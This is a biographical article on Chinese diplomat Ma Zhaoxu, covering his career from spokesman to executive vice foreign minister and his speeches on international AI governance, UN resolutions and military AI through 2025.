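# Ma Zhaoxu: career of a Chinese diplomat and part in China's AI governance diplomacy

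## From spokesman to United Nations ambassador, 1987–2019

Ma Zhaoxu, born in September 1963, is a Chinese diplomat and Executive Vice Foreign Minister, in charge of the foreign ministry's daily work under Foreign Minister Wang Yi. He was earlier the ministry's chief spokesman, then ambassador to Australia, and then permanent representative (ambassador) to the United Nations in Geneva and in New York. In 2025 he gave at least four speeches on the governance of artificial intelligence.

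*Ma Zhaoxu* (2019), a web profile that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since revised, gives Ma's rank as full minister and lists him as a member of the ministry's Communist Party committee. News reports tend to shorten the title. China Daily's *Vice-foreign minister visits US, meets senior officials* (2026) called him simply a vice minister in July 2026, and Xinhua's *La réunion des MAE du G20 s'est achevée sans communiqué conjoint* (2026) did the same when he spoke for China at the G20 foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta at the end of October.

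### Ranks, and whose words a diplomat speaks

Diplomats in the Chinese foreign ministry rise through many ranks. *Liu Jianchao*, the ministry's official biography of Ma's predecessor as spokesman, shows that he started as a staff member in the translation department in 1987 and became a counsellor only in 1998, after serving as attaché, third secretary, deputy division director and first secretary. Deputy directors-general and directors-general rank above counsellors and run the ministry's departments. Assistant ministers rank above them, and each oversees several departments. Another ministry biography records an official's promotion from director-general for Asian affairs to assistant minister in 2008. Vice ministers rank higher still, and one of them, the executive vice minister, runs the ministry from day to day. When Ma was promoted to that job in January 2023, the South China Morning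 Post's *China promotes Ma Zhaoxu to top deputy for new Foreign Minister* ranked him third in the ministry, behind the minister and the ministry's party chief.

The ministry created the role of spokesman in 1983. It is a duty rather than a rank, and its holders also have a post in the Information Department. Hua Chunying became a spokeswoman in November 2012 and shared the weekday briefings with a colleague; she was a deputy director of the department, according to Beijing Review (2012). Ma was the department's director-general, which made him the senior spokesman.

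Officials in any of these jobs speak for the government. A spokesman works from settled positions, and the ministry publishes the answers on its website. An ambassador delivers protests on instructions. Individuals can vary the tone somewhat but can change very little of the substance. Shi (2018), in *Ma Zhaoxu*, a newspaper profile, judged that the reshuffle of top diplomats then under way was unlikely to have much effect on how China makes its foreign policy. Ma's statements are therefore good evidence of what the Chinese government wanted other countries to hear, but not of what he privately thinks.

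### Education and early posts

Ma comes from Heilongjiang, in north-east China, and studied at Peking University. *Debater becomes spokesman for Foreign Ministry* (Li and Li, 2009) reports that he has a degree in international relations. Shi, more specifically, lists bachelor's and master's degrees from the department of international economics. The ministry's profile lists a doctorate in "Political Economics", and the biography in the United Nations Office at Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2016) lists a PhD without a subject. Neither names the university that awarded the doctorate. The UN biography also lists advanced studies at the London School of Economics in 1995. Shi writes that the ministry had been sending diplomats there since the early 1970s, including Yang Jiechi, who later rose to the Politburo.

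Ma was known to Chinese students before he became a diplomat. In 1986, according to UPI, he won the "best debater" award at the first Asian college students' debating competition, organised by the Singapore Broadcasting Corporation. Shi reports that more than twenty years later Ma recalled the contest and described public debate under agreed rules as a hallmark of a modern, civilised society.

Ma joined the ministry in 1987, starting in the Department of International Organizations and Conferences, which deals with the United Nations. He returned to that field repeatedly. The table is based on his UN biography as far as his Geneva posting.

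| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1987 to mid-1990s | Attaché, then third secretary: Department of International Organizations and Conferences, and China's mission to the United Nations |
| 1995–1996 | Deputy director, Department of International Organizations and Conferences |
| 1996–1999 | Several roles, State Council Foreign Affairs Office |
| 1999–2001 | Deputy director-general, Central Foreign Affairs Office of the Communist Party |
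| 2001–2002 | Counsellor, embassy in London |
| 2002–2004 | Minister counsellor, embassy in Belgium and mission to the European Community |
| 2004–2009 | Deputy director-general, Policy Research Department |
| 2009–2011 | Director-general, Information Department, and chief spokesman |
| 2011–2013 | Assistant minister of foreign affairs |
| 2013–2016 | Ambassador to Australia |
| 2016–2018 | Permanent representative in Geneva |
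| 2018–2019 | Permanent representative in New York |

From 1996 to 2001 Ma was outside the ministry, first at an office of the State Council (China's cabinet) and then at the party's own foreign affairs office, so he had worked close to the party leadership before his first senior embassy job. The UN biography lists him as a deputy throughout 2004 to 2009, but both Li and Li and Shi have him leading the department, under the name "policy planning", by the time he became spokesman. A promotion part-way through would explain the difference.

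### The spokesman's podium, 2009–2011

Ma took over the Information Department on 15 January 2009. He told guests at a ministry reception that his previous job had required a lot of thinking and that "now, I will have to practice my speaking ability", Li and Li reported. Shi later judged that Ma's composure set him apart from more combative colleagues, although people remember him best for his remarks on human rights.

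Ma gave an early version of an argument he would use many times when he answered Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, who had accused China in January 2010 of restricting the internet. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text of his answer, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Ma Zhaoxu's Remarks on China-related Speech* (2010), he first cited the internet's growth in China, which had 384 million users, 3.68 million websites and 180 million blogs by the end of 2009. He said that China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, that China has "its own national conditions and cultural traditions", and that it supervises the internet according to law, as other countries do. He also called China a major victim of hacking and asked for more international cooperation against it. Ma thus accepted online rules as a proper subject for cooperation between states, but left each government to decide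 what its own citizens may publish.

On 11 February 2010 the Beijing High People's Court announced that it had upheld the eleven-year sentence of Liu Xiaobo for "inciting subversion of state power". Liu, a writer, had helped to draft and circulate Charter 08, a petition for democratic reform. When a reporter raised the case at that day's briefing, Ma replied, "There are no dissidents in China." AFP's *China says it has 'no dissidents'* (2010) reports that, when asked to elaborate, he told reporters that they could judge for themselves whether such a group existed, and that he found the term questionable in China. According to a report reposted by the Taiwan Tati Cultural and Educational Foundation, he also said that China would tolerate no interference in its internal judicial affairs.

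The replies addressed the judgment more than the phrase. The European Union's delegation called the verdict "entirely incompatible with his right to freedom of expression", and Amnesty International took it as proof that China still had no independent judiciary. Jon Huntsman, the US ambassador, said that Liu should never have been sentenced. *Beijing High People's Court Affirms Liu Xiaobo's 11-Year Sentence* (2010), by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China, reported that the trial court had quoted passages critical of the Communist Party but had offered no evidence that Liu advocated violence. Liu's lawyers argued that the court had confused the party and the government with the state. Both courts also counted the hits on Liu's essays and noted that other websites had reposted them, which shows what supervising the internet "according to law" could involve.

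Ma argued that a court had convicted Liu under Chinese law. Liu's defenders objected to the law itself because it made political writing a crime, and a conviction under that law cannot answer their objection. Chinese legal scholars did try to answer it. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Gao Mingxuan of the International Association of Penal Law's China branch, who held that the verdict fitted both the criminal code and the limits on speech that international norms allow. The claim that China had no dissidents is harder to defend, since four Communist Party officials had signed a letter the month before asking for the verdict to be reversed. The Washington Examiner's *Beijing Bob* compared Ma to Saddam Hussein's information minister.

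The Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded Liu the Nobel Peace Prize on 8 October 2010, eight months after this exchange, though later accounts sometimes merge the two. The committee called him "the foremost symbol of this wide-ranging struggle for human rights", words that Human Rights House printed beside Ma's response. Ma had already said, when PEN American Center nominated Liu, that such an award would be "totally wrong", according to PEN America's *China warns against Nobel prize for leading dissident*.

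*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Ma Zhaoxu's Remarks* (2010), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives Ma's grounds for objecting to the award. He cited Alfred Nobel's will, which reserves the prize for work towards fraternity between nations, the reduction of armies and the holding of peace congresses. He called Liu "a criminal who broke China's laws" and said that Liu's actions ran against those purposes and that the award would damage relations with Norway. The published English text puts the word "dissident" in quotation marks, which helps to explain the February remark, because the ministry's vocabulary classed Liu as a convict and had no separate category for political opponents. Press versions of the statement were harsher than the ministry's English. The official text says the committee's choice "discredits" the prize, while MPR News' *Chinese dissident Liu wins Nobel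 Peace Prize* (2010) has "blasphemy" and Human Rights House has "obscenity". Ma returned to the subject four days after the award, and *Beijing Says Nobel Committee Disrespects China's Judicial System* (Ho, 2010) reported that the Chinese government was now holding the Norwegian government responsible.

China followed through on its warning to Norway. According to Linda Jakobson's analysis for The Asan Forum, China cancelled free trade negotiations and an annual human rights dialogue, its foreign ministry would not receive the Norwegian ambassador for three years, and Norwegian salmon exports to China fell sharply.

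### Assistant minister, then Canberra, 2011–2016

Ma was assistant minister from 2011 to 2013, between his time as spokesman and his posting to the embassy in Canberra, though short accounts of his career often omit this period. The UN biography and Xinhua's *China's new permanent representative to UN at Geneva formally takes office* (2016) both give these dates. Shi lists Ma's responsibilities in the post as international organisations, arms control and international economics.

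Ma went to Australia as ambassador in 2013. On 23 November that year, China declared an air defence identification zone over the East China Sea, an area outside national airspace where a country expects aircraft to identify themselves and may send fighters to inspect those that do not. The zone covered the islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China the Diaoyu, which both countries claim. Two days later, Australia's foreign affairs department summoned Ma to convey its concern and ask what China intended. *China's announcement of an air-defence identification zone over the East China Sea* (Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs, 2013) then called the timing and manner of the declaration "unhelpful" and repeated Australia's opposition to "coercive or unilateral actions to change the status quo". Jakobson recounts that Ma returned to the department on 27 November to protest in turn against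 Australia's "finger-pointing" and "groundless accusations".

Chinese officials said Australia had taken Japan's side on a question of sovereignty. Julie Bishop, the foreign minister, replied that Australia took no side on who owned the islands and was worried about miscalculation. Jakobson had some sympathy with the Chinese complaint. She pointed out that China and Japan disagreed about what the status quo was, so a promise to defend it could hardly sound neutral to either of them. Wang Yi made the same complaint to Bishop in Beijing, in stronger terms, about a week after Ma's protest.

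Jakobson expected China to retaliate, perhaps by stalling the free trade talks until after the next Australian election. Instead, the two governments signed the China-Australia Free Trade Agreement on 17 June 2015, and Ma spent part of that year promoting it. In an article in *The Australian* in late September, he called the agreement balanced and beneficial to both countries, and urged Australians not to let it slip away, according to Xinhua's *Chinese ambassador urges Australia not to let China-Australia FTA slip away* (2015).

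He had to persuade opponents of the agreement in Australia. The Labor opposition promised in The Australian's *Abbott's free trade agreement with China threatens local job opportunities* (2015) to restore a rule requiring employers on projects worth more than A$150 million to show first that they could not find local workers. It also promised to protect skills and safety standards, and trade unions campaigned along the same lines. Laurenceson (2019), in *The China-Australia Free Trade Agreement and Australia's labour market*, found that Chinese companies had no special labour agreements in force with the Australian government, and that nobody had reported unsafe work practices connected with the deal. These findings suggest that the fears were overdone and that Ma was right about jobs, at least up to 2019, but they do not test his wider claim that the agreement would strengthen political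 trust.

Ma's other newspaper campaign that year concerned the South China Sea. In May he wrote in a Western Australian daily that China had "indisputable sovereignty" over the islands there and their adjacent waters, on historical and legal grounds. Xinhua's *China maintains navigation freedom in South China Sea* (2015) summarised the article. Ma also reassured readers that China has every reason to keep the sea lanes peaceful, because its own trade and energy imports use them. That is a serious reassurance for an exporter of iron ore and coal, and it suited his Western Australian readers. It offers less to the other governments that claim the islands, because it depends on China's interests and leaves no room for their own claims.

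### Geneva and New York, 2016–2019

Ma presented his credentials in Geneva on 6 April 2016. There he again dealt with matters he had handled as spokesman, now in the Human Rights Council, the United Nations body of 47 elected member states that debates governments' human rights records and adopts resolutions on them. In March and September 2017 he delivered joint statements in the Council on behalf of a group of 140 countries. According to Shi's summary, the statements called for an end to the dominance of one or several countries, which Shi reads as veiled criticism of the United States. They also held that states should promote human rights through dialogue and cooperation, on the basis of sovereign equality and non-interference, and should not politicise them. Finally, they endorsed "a community with a shared future for humanity", Xi Jinping's phrase for his view of world order.

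Little in this was new, since Ma's comments on Liu's appeal in 2010 had rested on the same principles of sovereign equality and non-interference. In 2010, however, China had answered Western governments' criticism on its own, while in Geneva Ma read out China's position as that of most of the world's states, many of them without a seat on the Council. Governments can easily add their names to a joint statement, and doing so doesn't bind them to anything. Even so, 140 names made it harder for Western governments to present their own view of human rights as the view of the international community.

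The statements were part of the Chinese government's push for what it calls "human rights with Chinese characteristics", which, Shi writes, drew scepticism because of China's own record, especially in Tibet and Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, accused China in a 2017 report of interfering with the UN's human rights machinery. One of its examples was Xi's visit that January to the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, when UN officials barred activists and non-governmental organisations, closed meeting rooms and car parks, and sent many of the office's roughly 3,000 staff home early. Ma was China's ambassador there at the time, but Shi's account does not establish what part he had in the UN's decisions. The joint statements are firmer evidence of his work in Geneva because he delivered them himself.

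Ma became China's ambassador to the United Nations in January 2018, after the post had been vacant for almost four months. He presented his credentials to Secretary-General António Guterres on 30 January. *Beijing becoming key global player, China's new UN envoy says* (Hong, 2018) quoted him as saying that China was "increasingly approaching the center of the world stage", that power among countries had become more balanced, and that the system of global governance was changing faster. China's leaders were stressing the same themes. A month earlier, Xi had told China's ambassadors to take an active part in global governance, and in mid-January a front-page commentary in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, had urged China to fill the space the United States was leaving under Donald Trump. Pang Zhongying, an analyst in Beijing whom Shi interviewed, took such language as a sign that Xi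 wanted China to have a much greater say in world politics, and expected the UN post to become more important as a result.

As UN ambassador, Ma also held China's seat in the Security Council for about a year and a half. The Council handles questions of war and peace, and China is one of its five permanent members with a veto. *Veteran diplomat appointed vice-foreign minister* (Wang, 2019) shows him addressing the Council on 5 February 2019 and reports that he paid farewell calls on Guterres and the president of the General Assembly, María Fernanda Espinosa Garcés, on 8 July. About a week later he was a vice minister in Beijing, responsible for international organisations and conferences, the international economy and arms control, the same fields he had overseen as assistant minister before his posting to Canberra.

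## AI enters a vice minister's portfolio, 2019–2024

The State Council announced Ma's appointment as vice minister on 17 July 2019 and removed Zhang Jun as assistant minister in the same notice, according to Xinhua's *State Council appoints, removes officials* (2019). Zhang took over Ma's old post in New York. AI was not among the duties Wang listed for Ma, but it soon came up in two of them, arms control and international organisations. Diplomats in Geneva were already discussing military uses of AI in arms control talks, and governments later began negotiating general principles for AI at the United Nations.

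### Where AI sits in the foreign ministry

The ministry's website suggests which officials handle AI. The Department of Arms Control has a page called *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, next to its pages on nuclear issues, chemical and biological weapons, outer space and conventional arms. Only one of the seven documents on the page is specifically about military AI. The others include China's general principles for AI and its plan for AI capacity building, which means helping countries, mainly developing ones, gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. The website also files two of Ma's speeches that are not about weapons under this department, *Developing AI for Good and for All* (May 2025) and *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (July 2025).

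The most likely explanation is that the arms control department first dealt with AI as a weapons question and kept the subject as it widened, so AI came to Ma along with arms control. This is an inference from how China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs files its documents. The ministry describes the department's work as arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control and security, without naming AI. However, the department's head, Sun Xiaobo, was also the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs by August 2026, which supports the inference.

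### The 2021 paper on military AI

In December 2021, Li Song, China's ambassador for arms control, presented a paper setting out China's position on military AI at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs, and its members had been discussing autonomous weapons for several years. Li said that great powers in particular should "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

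*Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) has eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation. China asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and to ensure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law. Its most concrete requests concerned human control: people should be able to suspend a weapon system at any time, operators should be properly trained, and a human should always be responsible. China also wanted rich countries to help poorer ones regulate AI, and it opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" to restrict trade in the technology.

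However, China did not propose a ban or a way to check whether armed forces were following the rules, and it accepted that countries would go on developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, an Indian commentary, concluded that China wanted to start a discussion and present itself as a responsible power. That seems fair for most of China's paper, although a requirement that humans can always stop a weapon would be a real constraint if states agreed on what it meant. The following year, in a working paper for weapons talks, China (2022) welcomed the "positive feedback" on these proposals.

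China issued a second position paper in November 2022, broadening its position from weapons to the ethics of AI in general. China Daily (2022) reported on it while the weapons convention's members were again meeting in Geneva.

Ma's name does not appear in the 2021 paper or in the newspaper's account of its presentation. As the vice minister in charge of arms control, he would normally have overseen such a document, but this is a guess based on his duties. That year he often worked publicly on other parts of his portfolio. In one fortnight of April 2021, according to the ministry's list of its leaders' *Activities*, he explained China's climate targets, spoke at a UN meeting on vaccines and received the head of the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific.

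### Promotion and relations with the United States, 2023

Ma was promoted to executive vice minister in January 2023, which made him the top deputy to the new foreign minister, Qin Gang. The South China Morning Post reported that Ma had once been seen as a contender for foreign minister and for ambassador to the United States.

By June he seemed to have taken on relations with the United States as well. When Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, visited Beijing that month, Ma sat next to Qin in one meeting and next to Wang Yi, then the Communist Party's top diplomat, in another. *In Blinken meetings, China signals new point man on US relations*, also in the South China Morning Post, described the seating as a sign of his new role. Earlier in the month, Ma had also been the most senior Chinese official to meet Daniel Kritenbrink and Sarah Beran, two American officials who came to prepare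 for the visit. One vice minister customarily oversees American affairs, working with the foreign minister, the ambassador in Washington and the department for North America and Oceania. Ma had never worked directly on North America, but an observer told the newspaper that this would not be a problem.

Ma also continued to work on his older subjects. In March 2024 he told the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that there was great potential for work in its field, according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Leadership Transition Assembly* (2024). That July he discussed food and farming with the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, according to the FAO's *Bilateral meeting with H.E. Ma Zhaoxu, Vice Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2024).

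The G20 foreign ministers' meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 21 and 22 February 2024 illustrates how little of Ma's job concerned AI. He represented China there, and Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, reported that he called for closer coordination of economic policy, reform of global economic governance and a ceasefire in Gaza. He also proposed a larger international peace conference on the Middle East and explained China's position on Ukraine and on the Red Sea, where the Houthis were attacking ships. The report does not mention AI. On the first day, Mao Ning, a ministry spokeswoman in Beijing, said that the G20 was not a platform for resolving security issues, but Ma had to discuss several in Rio.

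### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles on AI, on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The forum is a summit for the countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The day before, the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a nonbinding list of suggestions to other governments. It starts from a "people-centered approach", under which AI should increase human wellbeing, provided it does not endanger public safety or people's rights and interests. Developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Governments should test systems according to their risk,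 and it should be possible to review, monitor and trace what AI does. Much of this would be familiar to regulators in Europe or America. The initiative does not specify who would do the testing or what would happen to a system that failed.

The passages on relations between states are more distinctive. In them, China says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States, but American chip controls are the obvious example. International Business Times highlighted these passages in its report and noted that the United States and Singapore had recently aligned their AI frameworks.

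The Initiative also calls for respect for national sovereignty. It says that companies supplying AI abroad should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". Ma had argued much the same about the internet in 2010, when he told Hillary Clinton that China supervised it under its own laws. A foreign government could cite the Initiative's provisions against Chinese propaganda, and the Chinese government could cite them to justify censoring what a foreign chatbot tells its citizens.

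The last main point is about institutions. China wants developing countries to have more say, and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international body to govern AI. It also wants decisions by consensus, which would protect small countries from having rules imposed on them but would also let any large country hold up an agreement.

Parts of the Initiative's wording come from the 2021 military paper. Both texts call for major countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, and both object to "ideological lines" in technology. This suggests that the Initiative was based on the earlier paper, which would fit a leading role for the arms control department. But other bodies also had an interest, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the Initiative on its website.

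There is no sign that Ma took part in the launch. Xi announced the Initiative, and a ministry spokesperson summarised it the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Zhang (2023), Ma's successor in New York, signed the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asking the UN Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative to member states. Zhang listed it under five items of the General Assembly's agenda, including technology for sustainable development, information security and the treaty banning biological weapons. These items overlapped with the fields that Ma had received in 2019.

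### Talks with Washington, May 2024

Ma's first documented contact with AI diplomacy came through his work on the United States. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed at a November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, to hold government talks on AI. The two sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to a Chinese account that the newsletter Geopolitechs translated. The talks produced very limited consensus and no agreement, according to the newsletter.

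Yang brought a large delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the party's foreign affairs office. AI policy in China clearly involved far more people than one vice minister or department.

Ma went to Washington about two weeks later. On 30 May he met Kurt Campbell, the Deputy Secretary of State. According to the US State Department's *Deputy Secretary Campbell's Meeting with PRC Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu* (2024), they reviewed progress on what the presidents had agreed at Woodside, including "talks on artificial intelligence risks and safety". AI was one of many topics. Ma met Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, the same day. The White House's *Readout of Principal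 Deputy National Security Advisor Jon Finer's Meeting* (2024) covers Taiwan, the South China Sea, Ukraine, the Middle East, North Korea and the drug trade, but not AI.

### The United Nations, July to October 2024

Meanwhile, both governments took their ideas on AI to the UN General Assembly. The United States went first, with a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. More than 120 other countries backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

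China followed on 1 July with a resolution on AI capacity building, which also passed without a vote. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports that Fu Cong, who had by then replaced Zhang as ambassador, introduced the draft and that it had more than 140 co-sponsors.

The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), applies only to civilian AI. It encourages richer countries to offer training, technical help, joint research and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so no company or government has to transfer any. It calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which China could use as an argument against export controls. It also asks the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties that developing countries face, but "within existing resources",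 so the UN would get no new money for the work.

The resolution's wording had to differ substantially from that of China's own Initiative to win everyone's agreement. The resolution repeatedly calls for respect for human rights, a term the Initiative never uses, referring instead to people's "rights and interests". The Initiative also supports talks on a UN institution to govern AI, but the resolution gives the UN a central role only in "international development cooperation".

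China had both commercial and diplomatic reasons to take up the cause. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a study from the University of Łódź, argues that China uses capacity building to present itself as a leader of developing countries and to make a good impression in future markets for Chinese technology. The offer of help still has value, since many of those countries lack the computers and trained staff they would need.

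Ma joined in after the resolution passed, speaking by video in early September 2024 at the opening of a Shanghai workshop on AI capacity building that China organised with the UN. His speech, *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance* (2024), is the clearest evidence of his involvement in AI before 2025. He told the participants that developing countries had "yet to benefit fully" from AI and that the gap was making development more uneven. He cited Xi's Initiative and the July resolution, and presented the workshop as proof that China "not only proposes ideas but also follows with action". The speech was short, mostly ceremonial and contained no new policy, but it shows that by then the ministry was using one of its most senior diplomats to speak on AI.

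Later that month, Wang Yi, once again foreign minister, spoke for China at the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting in New York on reforming international cooperation. Ma had told the workshop that he hoped the summit would build consensus on AI and strengthen the UN's "leading role" in governing it.

On 22 September the General Assembly adopted the summit's main agreement, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The fifth and last objective of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is to improve the international governance of AI. The ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* sets out governments' promise to create an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others would discuss the subject. The Assembly did not settle how both would work until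 August 2025, in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

China had already been preparing for such negotiations. In May 2023 the ministry complained in *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023) that a "certain country" was using technology and trade as weapons and dividing the internet. The spokesman Lin Jian welcomed the compact when it passed, the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported. The compact gave the UN a permanent place in discussions of AI, though it did not go as far as the international institution that China had raised in its Initiative.

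Other officials did the visible work on the summit, and Ma's remarks in Shanghai are the only sign of his involvement in the run-up to the compact. Miao Deyu, an assistant minister, discussed the summit with the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, in June, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Miao Deyu Holds Talks with Deputy Secretary-General* (2024), and met her again in New York after the summit. China Daily's *China playing its part in galvanizing of collective efforts* (2024) shows Wang addressing the summit on 23 September. Two days later, at China's own meeting on AI capacity building at UN headquarters, Wang said that countries should not use AI to maintain hegemony, according to Global Times' *AI should not be used to maintain hegemony* (2024).

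At the meeting on capacity building, which Zambia co-hosted, China also announced a plan with ten actions on infrastructure, training, data, safety and the use of AI in industry. Two weeks later, its diplomats promoted the plan at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Their statement, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题"新兴技术"下的发言* (2024), also cited the July resolution and put its co-sponsors at 143. The resolution excludes military AI, but Chinese diplomats used it in an arms control body to argue for wider access to the technology.

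## Four speeches on AI governance in 2025

Between May and September 2025, Ma gave four speeches on AI governance, two in China and two at UN headquarters in New York. In addition to training workshops, he could now present China's proposal for a new international AI organisation. The UN was also about to open the Global Dialogue that governments had promised a year earlier.

### Beijing, 12 May

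Ma gave the first speech at the opening of the second Workshop on AI Capacity Building, at Tsinghua University. It followed a workshop in Shanghai that he had addressed by video. Participants came from nearly 40 countries and regional organisations, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies sent experts. In *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu At the Opening Ceremony*, Ma (2025) thanked the countries present for helping to pass China's 2024 resolution. Many of them also belonged to the "Group of Friends" on AI capacity building that China and Zambia had founded, so his audience was largely governments that already agreed with him.

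Ma argued for openness, fairness and joint governance. His example of openness was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had drawn worldwide attention that January. He said the models had "set a new paradigm for global AI development". The example suited his audience because anyone can download and adapt DeepSeek's models, including ministries and universities that cannot afford to train their own. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a suggestion, made at a Brookings Institution discussion, that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments. Participants also noted that Chinese companies were becoming less open under commercial pressure.

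Ma did not mention the political side of this openness. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever people use it. Users can retrain an open model to remove such censorship, but that takes the skills that many countries at the workshop were trying to acquire.

Ma said that AI was "not a game reserved for the wealthy nations or the rich people" and that digital dividends should not become "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to give equal weight to development and security and to write global standards under UN auspices. He mentioned human control only when summarising Xi's 2023 initiative. The workshop also included visits to leading Chinese AI companies, which fits the University of Łódź study's argument that capacity building helps China in future markets.

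### Shanghai, 26 July

Chinese Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July by proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body. The conference published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. That afternoon Ma explained the proposal and the plan to a high-level meeting of officials and foreign guests.

Ma set WAICO three goals:

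- **Innovation:** WAICO would be "a platform connecting supply with demand" and would remove barriers to the movement of "production factors" between countries, which presumably include capital, data and skilled workers.
- **Development:** it would help developing countries catch up, by carrying out the 2024 resolution and China's own capacity-building plan.
- **Governance:** it would bring countries' strategies, rules and technical standards closer together, and so gradually produce a global framework.

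Chinese companies would be obvious suppliers on such a platform, and Ma said he hoped to use the "first mover advantage of China, especially Shanghai", where WAICO would probably have its headquarters. He left the other arrangements to talks with countries that wanted to join. He did not say who would pay for WAICO, how its members would vote or whether its decisions would bind them.

Ma was more definite about the United Nations, saying that WAICO would "complement the efforts of the U.N. and its relevant specialized agencies" and that the UN would be the "main channel" for AI governance, China's standard phrase for the role it wants the UN to have. He used the phrase again that day when he met Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies. Gill praised China's role in AI governance and hoped for more practical cooperation, according to the Chinese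 foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025). The ministry's account does not mention WAICO, so it is not evidence that Gill endorsed the new organisation.

Ma told the meeting that the Action Plan would turn agreed principles into "concrete actions". Most of the thirteen points in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) concern development, including data centres and clean power, open-source software, shared data, energy-saving chips and the use of AI in public services. The tenth point, on safety, is more specific than anything in Ma's speech. It asks governments to assess risks promptly, manage AI systems by category and tier, build a system for testing them, and share information about threats. Another suggestion is that countries could recognise each other's safety assessments.

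Ma mentioned the plan's aim of keeping AI safe and controllable but not the testing. The plan does not specify which test results should keep a system off the market, who would decide, or by when. It asks governments only to "explore" the tiers.

### The Security Council, 24 September

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the Council's debate on AI and international peace and security. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, spoke first and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Mishra reports in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* that Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by the following year. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, then told the Council that scientists still did not know how to build AI that would always follow instructions. He asked for technical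 ways to check that countries were keeping any agreements they made.

The UN press account, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, covers Ma's speech in one sentence. The fullest record is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). In it, Ma says that AI must remain under human control and that countries should "prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention". He asked major countries in particular to be prudent with military AI to avoid an arms race, and cited China's 2021 paper on the subject. He also wanted the Council to consider how terrorists and criminal networks might misuse AI, and supported using AI in peacekeeping.

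Ma's aim was close to Guterres's, but he did not endorse a treaty or a deadline. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, who had spoken just before him, wanted to prohibit applications without "meaningful human control". Ma's wording was narrower. If a weapon chose its own targets but a soldier could in theory call it back, it might satisfy Ma's wording but not Asif's.

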